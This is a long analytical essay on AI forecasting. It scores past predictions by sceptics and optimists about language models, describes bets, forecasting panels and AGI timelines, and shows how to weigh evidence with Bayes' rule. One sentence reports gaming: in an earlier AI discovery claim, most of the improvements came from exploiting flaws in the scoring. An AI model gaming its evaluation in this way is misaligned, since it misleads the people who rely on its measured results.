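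In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved for a long time despite large rewards. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported. The proof suggests that language models can contribute more to research than those tools do. Still, nobody can quickly test whether a new learning algorithm will scale to AGI, whereas Lean can check a proof.

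METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the search for a new paradigm sped up by the same factor, Alexander's 25% chance of one within three years would rise to between 30% and 50%. But AI may help much more with refining existing models than with replacing them, and OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its newest models.

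### What the paradigm question changes

The paradigm question strongly affects which evidence forecasters should use. If Alexander is right about the handover, they can extend the trends in language models whether or not those models become AGI. If Byrnes is right, time horizons and the number of data centres are of little use for predicting the date, except to the extent that language models speed up the search.

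The dispute over whether AGI needs a new paradigm matters less for whether it could arrive in the early 2030s. Ruthenis's range runs from about 2030 to 2040 and Byrnes's from about 2030 to 2050, so both overlap with the forecast of someone who thinks language models can lead to AGI but expects the remaining improvements to be slow. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs one advance like the transformer may have a forecast closer to that person's than to that of a sceptic who thinks it needs two.

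Even if people agreed about paradigms, some would still disagree about dates because they differ on how much AI speeds up research and what counts as AGI. Byrnes's standard for AGI includes founding a company and bringing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Someone whose standard is the ability to do most office work might agree with him about everything language models lack and still expect one to become AGI.

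## How predictions about the limits of language models have turned out

Sceptics and optimists have both made many predictions about language models, and some can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. The easiest predictions to check have a date, an outcome that anyone can observe, a probability, and a judge with no stake in the result.

The claim "language models are a dead end" gives no date and names no outcome, so it is compatible with any amount of progress so far, and nobody can say what would refute it short of AGI itself. A narrower claim, such as "no AI will score above 90% on this mathematics test before 2027", would be refuted as soon as an AI did so before that date.

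Forecasts should include probabilities, because someone who gave an event a 60% chance and someone who gave it a 99% chance shouldn't be scored the same if it doesn't happen. One forecaster used a good format, described in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five areas, the forecaster named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The easier task for games was to play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. If the probabilities were good, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. The scoring wasn't very independent, since the forecaster did it in August with a lot of help from two AI models.

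Bets usually force people to agree on a date and an outcome. The stakes also imply a probability. Someone who risks an amount s to win an amount w breaks even if the chance of winning is

p = s / (s + w)

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At those stakes, his side breaks even on average if the probability of winning is 20%. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes a rebound from a recession. The terms are clear, but the bet can't settle the dispute over paradigms, because any kind of AI could produce the growth.

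### A sceptic's predictions from March 2025

Ruthenis makes many specific claims in *A Bear Case* and admits doubt about them, which makes the essay worth scoring. It gives few dates and no probabilities, so some of these verdicts are a matter of judgement.

| Claim in March 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | The two improvements look similar in size, but the second took six months instead of two years | Probably wrong |
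| AI will most likely beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2025 | Models still failed more than half of the problems then, but solved about 94% by September 2026 | Wrong, by about nine months |
| Reasoning training will not generalise meaningfully beyond work that is easy to check | Mixed | Still open |
| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | OpenAI's models resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem | Wrong |
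| Software agents break down in complex code and will remain tools, not autonomous engineers | Agents complete many tasks that take people more than a day's work, but not reliably | Partly right |

Whether Ruthenis was right about GPT-5 is a close call. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, and GPT-5 scores about 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 if Epoch AI's index is comparable. But the original GPT-4 was weaker than GPT-4o, so the two steps may have been about equal. Ruthenis was also writing about the returns on ever larger pretraining runs, and GPT-5 did not test those because its run was smaller. He correctly expected OpenAI to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products rather than for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-4.

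On FrontierMath, the sceptic expected faster progress than actually occurred. He thought models could beat the benchmark without becoming much more useful. He also allowed that it might take years, and he never said what score would count as beating it. (The 94% comes from the writer Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts.)

The claim about reasoning training is hard to score because of the word "meaningfully". *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a post by Dwarkesh Patel, supports Ruthenis. Patel pointed out that companies were training models on particular office skills, such as making PowerPoint slides, which would be unnecessary if they expected the models to learn on the job soon. A commenter challenged Ruthenis by asking why successive Claude models had improved at Pokémon when, as far as the commenter knew, nobody had trained them on it. Ruthenis answered that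 the game breaks down into a fixed series of familiar tasks and keeps the player from wandering off course. That may be true, but if every success is explained afterwards as a set of familiar tasks, no result could count against the claim.

Ruthenis had reasonable grounds for doubting autonomous discovery by AI in March 2025. He examined three reports from the time. In one, most of the improvements came from exploiting flaws in the scoring. In another, scientists had chosen a problem they knew was ripe for solving and then picked the right hypothesis from the AI's list. However, he was wrong to expect later reports to fail in the same way.

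How well predictions about software have held up depends on how much reliability one demands. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR researcher in March 2026, considers 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, though not perfectly. In the same month, METR reported that many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software, would not be good enough to merge. Agents no longer fail as soon as code gets complicated, but someone still has to check their work.

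### The exception for mathematics

In March 2025 Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, and said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be wrong too. He narrowed this concession that autumn, before the most important results arrived. In his post *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, he argued that language models could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent. He meant that, given a precisely stated problem, they could do in hours what would take a mathematician ten years. He reasoned that people often need a new concept to make progress because they can hold only about seven ideas in mind at once, while a model can hold far more and might find an obscure theorem that fits the problem.

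This was a reasonable argument, and he made it in advance, but it discounted the one observation that the essay had singled out as a reason to reconsider. The essay had also predicted that by the end of 2025 he would have almost no doubt about his view. In the autumn he still gave other possibilities a 20% chance, including 10% for language models suddenly becoming generally intelligent.

By September 2026 Ruthenis had changed his position a lot. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, he grants that the current approach can reach superhuman performance at hacking, at "workmanlike" mathematics and at improving AI within the current paradigm. He had bet against the last of these a year earlier. He calls the technology revolutionary, perhaps on the scale of the industrial revolution, whereas in his 2025 essay he had accused enthusiasts of desperately wanting language models to matter more than they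 did. He still doubts that language models can reach the kind of intelligence that would transform everything, and says there has been almost no new evidence since 2022 that they can.

His main reason is that AI's mathematical results, including the one on Navier–Stokes, were "conceptually stale". He describes them as counterexamples and other constructions that took a lot of work to assemble from known pieces by known methods. He wrote this before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. That proof is not a counterexample, so his description no longer covers all of AI's major results, though the proof could still turn out to contain no new concepts.

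Some of Ruthenis's readers suggested ways to test this. One pointed out that others have to learn new ways of thinking to follow the best mathematicians' great work, while experts in the relevant field understand AI's results almost at once. If specialists had to spend months learning new concepts from an AI proof, that would count against Ruthenis. Another reader proposed training a model without any material on general relativity, then giving it one textbook and assigning it the work of a graduate research assistant. This second test is much better than asking whether a result feels stale, but only someone who controls the training data can run it.

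In 2025 readers also asked what would change Ruthenis's mind. One complained that his list, which included mastering Pokémon on the first attempt and solving coding, amounted to asking for AGI. Another defended the list, arguing that people have often wrongly assumed that a task requires general intelligence, as they once did with chess. The defender accepted that, with such a list, nobody might know AGI was close until the last moment.

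Mathematicians have been surprised too. In July 2025, after AI models did well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). The proof came 16 months later. Litt had said only that nobody could see it coming, and he allowed that researchers might soon overcome the obstacles, but anyone who took his answer as a confident "no" would have been badly misled.

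### LeCun's table and Marcus's wall

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun made an unusually testable prediction about what language models couldn't learn from text. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, language models could answer such questions correctly.

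LeCun said "never," and models have since succeeded, so his example was clearly wrong. Later models might have read the answer, since his example had become famous, but they can also handle variations that nobody has written about. Many newer models also learn from images, but the early ones that succeeded learned only from text. His broader claim that text is a poor foundation for acting in the physical world remains open, because robots still can't do ordinary housework.

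Gary Marcus's best-known prediction, made in his March 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall", is much harder to score. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, singles out two of the essay's arguments. One was that the measures that improved with scale, such as how well a model predicts words, didn't capture genuine comprehension. Scoring that argument requires a test of comprehension. The other was that scaling laws are only observations and "might not hold forever", which can't be wrong because it only says that something might happen.

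The claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall" was plainly wrong if it meant that deep learning would stop gaining important abilities. It holds up much better as a claim that larger pretraining runs alone would not be enough, since most of the gains of the next few years came from elsewhere. In September 2022, Marcus wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that he meant compositionality above all, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. That is more specific, but he gave no date by which the prediction could be judged.

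The replies to Marcus were no better as predictions. Sam Altman mocked his confidence, and LeCun wrote that neither AI nor cars with AI driving assistance were hitting a wall. LeCun's view of language models is now quite close to the view of Marcus's that he ridiculed.

In October 2025 Marcus declared "Game over" for the hope that language models would soon lead to AGI. His evidence included an exaggerated claim about mathematics by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, which Demis Hassabis had publicly criticised. Marcus was right about that claim, but the episode showed only what models couldn't do at the time. Seven months later an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture.

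He also made a business forecast in February 2025, telling readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon". *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet on a similar question with clearer terms. One party would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was, so that party would break even if the chance of a crash was about 17%. The other party has already asked for payment, after Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026.

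In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu scores another prominent critic's claims about the industry. Zitron had suggested that the big technology companies were turning to AI because they had run out of ways to grow. Microsoft's revenue then grew by 15% in 2024, 17% in 2025 and 18% in the first half of 2026. These figures give the optimists little support on AGI, because sales don't test whether a language model can become generally intelligent.

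### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most disciplined personal record of predictions. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, most of them marked "no earlier than" or "by" a certain year. He has reviewed them every year since without changing the original wording.

Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts language models as that next big thing, but admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. He had also said that someone had already written the key paper, and the transformer paper had come out in June 2017.

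But language models are a form of deep learning, and in his 2018 table Brooks predicted something beyond it. Read literally, the prediction has not come true and has about a year left. He deserves credit for expecting a big change at about the right time, but not for predicting that the field would move on from deep learning, which is the part that matters for the dispute over paradigms.

The format also makes Brooks's record look better than it would if each prediction included a latest date as well as an earliest one. Suppose someone predicts that no robot will be able to help elderly people wash and get out of bed before 2028. That prediction fails only if progress is surprisingly fast, and it counts as correct whether the robot arrives in 2028 or never. Brooks gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether he thought an earlier date was barely possible or quite likely.

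In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) judged seven of his predictions before their dates had passed. He marked six as correct, all of them predictions that something would happen "no earlier than" a given date. He conceded that the seventh, that space tourists would be making regular suborbital flights by 2026, had been too optimistic. These early verdicts are probably right, but an outside judge would normally wait until the dates had passed.

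Brooks has also added a category that he calls "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened sooner than he predicted but not in the way people had promised. In 2018 he said that no driverless taxi service would offer free choice of pickup and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. To a passenger, Waymo already does this. Brooks objects that people at Waymo can give the cars instructions remotely, and that gig workers help when, for example, someone leaves a door open. He has a point, since the original promise was a car that needed no such help. Still, he introduced the rule after the fact and applies it himself. (He did relax his standard for another prediction, and accepted Waymo's kind of service when judging whether driverless taxis would reach 50 cities before 2028.)

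His newer predictions, for the years up to 2036, are harder to score. One is that language models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. Two fair judges could easily disagree about whether that had come true.

### Deadlines that optimists missed

In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one human would arrive "probably around the end of next year". In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against him, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. No such AI had arrived by the end of 2025. By then models were better than most people at many intellectual tasks, but they still failed at work that plenty of people do well.

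In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. The forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole, but much closer to correct inside the leading AI companies. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, or whether code counts as AI-written if an engineer specifies and corrects it, so his prediction is easier to defend but less useful.

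Other optimistic claims were too vague to check against a deadline. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote that "the Game is Over" and that everything was now about scale. Marcus quotes this as an example of faith in scaling alone, though de Freitas also mentioned making models safer and more efficient.

Insiders have also underestimated progress. A METR researcher had expected agents to still fail about half the time on 24-hour software tasks at the end of 2026, but by March of that year no longer found that plausible (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

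### Alexander's bet on images

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to draw complicated scenes correctly within three years. At the time, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw the right objects but often combined them wrongly. For example, if someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

Vitor thought solving this would take an AI with a real model of the world, and called the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as AGI itself. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of it, and such problems to go away after a few months of research.

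Alexander gives the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the bettors would give the best available image model five fixed prompts and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
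| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's approval |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, after only three months, counting three of Imagen's pictures as correct. Readers objected, so the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff look at the images, and they accepted one. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red. Without an independent judge, an optimist would have wrongly recorded a success.

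Other people were too optimistic about the timing as well. The 85 people who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a community forecast of 90%, but the question resolved as "No". Alexander won the bet, but his estimate of "a few months" was too short by more than two years.

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but disputed what the win proved. He pointed out in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt that failed, a long one about a fox, a newspaper and a raven.

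Memorised prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scene he had made up for his own tests, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The model had become better at combining objects in general, but still failed when there were too many unusual details. This is decent evidence against Vitor's view, since nobody had built AGI by June 2025, but weak evidence that the problem was solved.

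Marcus then predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in language models. He did not define "easy", but his own test could serve as a definition, since he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen mistakes that a teenager would notice. If he and a neutral judge agreed to repeat that search in December 2027, the prediction would be as clear as the original bet.

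### Marcus against Brundage

Marcus has a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they made it. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges whom both accept will decide.

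The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books. Others include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The AI may be adapted somewhat to each task, using perhaps $1 million in computing power and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. None of the tasks is physical, partly because the two men didn't want the result to depend on progress in hardware.

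Brundage risks ten times as much as Marcus, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. According to the bet's terms, the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

The outcome is open, but two of the tasks already look different than they did in 2024. One is to translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, succeeding on all 20 test papers. This now seems within reach, given the 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis. Another is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. A judge could accept OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes as such a discovery, or could agree with Ruthenis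 that it used known ideas and reject it for that reason.

Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks. If no AI writes a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, AI must complete all the other eight, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. He could therefore lose even if AI improved enormously. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but seven would not be strong evidence against it.

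### When a modified system succeeds

Many of these disputes depend on what counts as a language model. Alexander's winning images came from GPT-4o, which produces pictures with the same network that handles text, whereas DALL-E 2 gradually turned random noise into an image. Although someone could say that image generation needed a new method, the change was towards language models, and Alexander had guessed that a better language model would be the answer.

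Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of reasoning training, a mathematician, and Lean, which rejected its mistakes. The proof is therefore consistent with the claim that pretraining alone is insufficient, but it refutes the claim that a system built around a language model can't contribute to a result of that importance. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-assisted mathematics, says companies see combining machine learning's insights with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence. Marcus could fairly call that combination a hybrid, as he does with other tools.

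Whether a reasoning model's success counts against a sceptic depends on what the sceptic had ruled out. Marcus's claim about pure scaling excluded very little, so reasoning models don't contradict it. But in February 2025 he also wrote that giving models extra time to reason was "probably not enough" to rescue the enterprise, because it would help mainly with mathematics and code. A reasoning model's success outside those fields is a fair test of that claim. Ruthenis ruled out every known way of improving language models, including reinforcement learning and agents. He therefore can't dismiss a success on the grounds that the model had reasoning training, and he hasn't tried to.

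A change to the network itself would be harder to classify. One commenter on Ruthenis's September 2026 post mentions an allegation that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its input through the same layers more than once, so it can do more steps of reasoning before it writes anything. If the allegation is true, both camps could cite the change as support for their view.

Sceptics could list in advance which changes to a language model their predictions allow, so that nobody would need to decide afterwards whether a system was a pure language model. For example, someone could predict that before 2030, no system whose largest component learned mainly by predicting text will run a small shop at a profit for a year, whatever tools, memory or further training its developers add. An auditor could then judge whether the prediction had held.

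## What a forecasting record says about the next step

Famous predictions are a poor sample of what people expected, because people choose what to predict and others choose which predictions to repeat. Forecasting panels give a fairer picture, since everyone answers the same questions and the organisers keep all the answers. Several panels have forecast AI progress since 2022, and on most measurable questions it was faster than their members expected.

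### How groups of forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields. Others were superforecasters, most of whom, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

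On four questions about AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, surprised both groups most. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they were not simply cautious about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they overestimated by a factor of 30 or more how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

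Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, the result is a reason to start from the trend and depart from it only with a good argument.

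AI enthusiasts' forecasts were more accurate on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
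| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of the forecasters probably knew that OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath, so their forecast of 40% was less bold than it looks. Their error on revenue is more striking, because they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone and still expected only about half of what the companies earned.

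Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes the widest comparison, scoring 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who heard a leader promise something in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The scoring is probably less precise for leaders, because their remarks in interviews are harder to score than a panel's numbers.

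Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that score a year early. He also expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a pace midway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in the wrong units. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If the odds that a model solves a problem double every few months, a score that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who saw the first step and added two points each time would have expected a final score of 14%.

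The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Panels even underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, three groups predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment. In July, FRI announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come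 from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. That is a fair objection to calling the result "parity", but the groups were predicting results on the same benchmark, so it doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none.

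### AGI forecasts that are still open

Current forecasts of AGI are more than twenty years apart, partly because people define it differently. The latest dates for its arrival come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among detailed forecasts, the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its new dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Scott Alexander gives his own forecast in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" but never defines AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction, as Jason Lee points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026).

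| Forecaster | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
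| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The LEAP experts' median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' figures imply even odds only in the late 2050s. FRI also worded the question to ask when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises this kind of wording in an earlier question, and FRI corrected its report of that result, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

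The panel may also have been unaware of recent progress. Its experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May.

The AI Futures Project's record is better but uneven. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measures in their scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

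The group has also changed its dates repeatedly. At the end of 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed his prediction back to "around 2030", as reported in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. By April 2026 his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group wrote that improving its model had shifted its median for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence had.

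The update reports that in November 2026 all its authors thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic's faster pace, which they took to mean that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that at under 4%.

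A figure this surprising is a reason to doubt the model, as Lifland and colleagues do, and also to doubt the figure itself, since METR gave a wide range for the overall speed-up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

### What fast progress does to the odds

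Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a successful prediction should change someone's mind. Take two views, that continued improvement of language models will lead to AGI and that it won't. Then

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | incremental view) / P(evidence | sceptical view)

Suppose the incremental and sceptical views start out equally likely, and that progress as fast as what we have seen had a 60% chance under the incremental view and a 10% chance under the sceptical one. Seeing that progress moves the odds to 6 to 1 in favour of the incremental view, a probability of about 86%.

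But a sceptic might have expected fast progress wherever a computer can check the answers, and doubted only that it would spread to other work. If that sceptic gave the observed progress a 50% chance, the odds become only 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. The benchmark scores and proofs are therefore almost no evidence against this sceptic, though they are strong evidence against the first.

Real sceptics differ in this way too. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's mathematical breakthroughs in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", so Marcus almost certainly gave them less than a 50% chance. Ruthenis had written by that autumn that language models might automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent, so the later results count much less against Ruthenis. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE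 tasks* is also fairly close to the second kind of sceptic's view. It reports that new models kept exceeding expectations in 2026, but singles out software tasks that are easy and cheap to check.

A sceptic who says only that language models will "eventually" disappoint gains little credibility when one does, because the prediction avoided the risk of being wrong. Imagine ten possible rates of progress, from none at all to AGI within a year. A sceptic who won't commit to any of them in effect gives each a 10% chance, so no outcome can refute them. Suppose a second forecaster puts 60% on one rate and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining nine. The odds move 6 to 1 in the second forecaster's favour if the chosen rate occurs, and 2.25 to 1 in the sceptic's favour if any other rate does.

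The forecast for 2027 can be scored in the same way. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and another gives a 2% chance. If that happens, the odds shift by a factor of 25 towards the first person, and if it doesn't, they shift by a factor of about 2 towards the second. The absence of such AI by the end of 2027 would therefore be only mild evidence against the AI Futures Project. It would be even weaker evidence that a new paradigm is needed, because someone can expect language models to lead to AGI in 2040.

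### One trend, counted many times

Applying the factor of six again for every new success is correct only if the successes are independent, meaning that once you have assumed one of the views, learning the first result doesn't help you predict the others. Five independent successes would give odds of 6^5, or 7,776 to 1.

Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in its survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying ability. If so, getting all five forecasts right is only slightly stronger evidence than getting one right.

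Forecasters also share sources. One reader of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) was struck by how much everyone relied on METR's time horizons, which are "only one data set". The AI Futures Project had the same worry. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to automating a company's coding, or whether any finite one would, and they began to use revenue and engineers' productivity instead. In November they compared half a dozen methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, and several other methods used data from Anthropic, so the rough agreement is less reassuring than it would be if each method had its own evidence.

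### Whose predictions get counted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression from Todd's review. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

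Both can be right, because the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions. People repeat a claim that AI will soon replace a profession, whereas nobody repeats a forecast that it will score 32% on a mathematics test. A sample of loud optimists will therefore tend to make AI look overhyped, just as a sample of sceptics who said "never" will make it look unstoppable. (Five predictions would be too few to show much in any case.)

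Choosing forecasters by their success has a similar problem. If a thousand people guess, some will be right by luck, and their next forecasts will get the attention. A long record of dated predictions helps if it includes the failures. The *State of AI Report* keeps such a record reasonably well. According to Jason Lee, it judged two of its ten predictions for the past year correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

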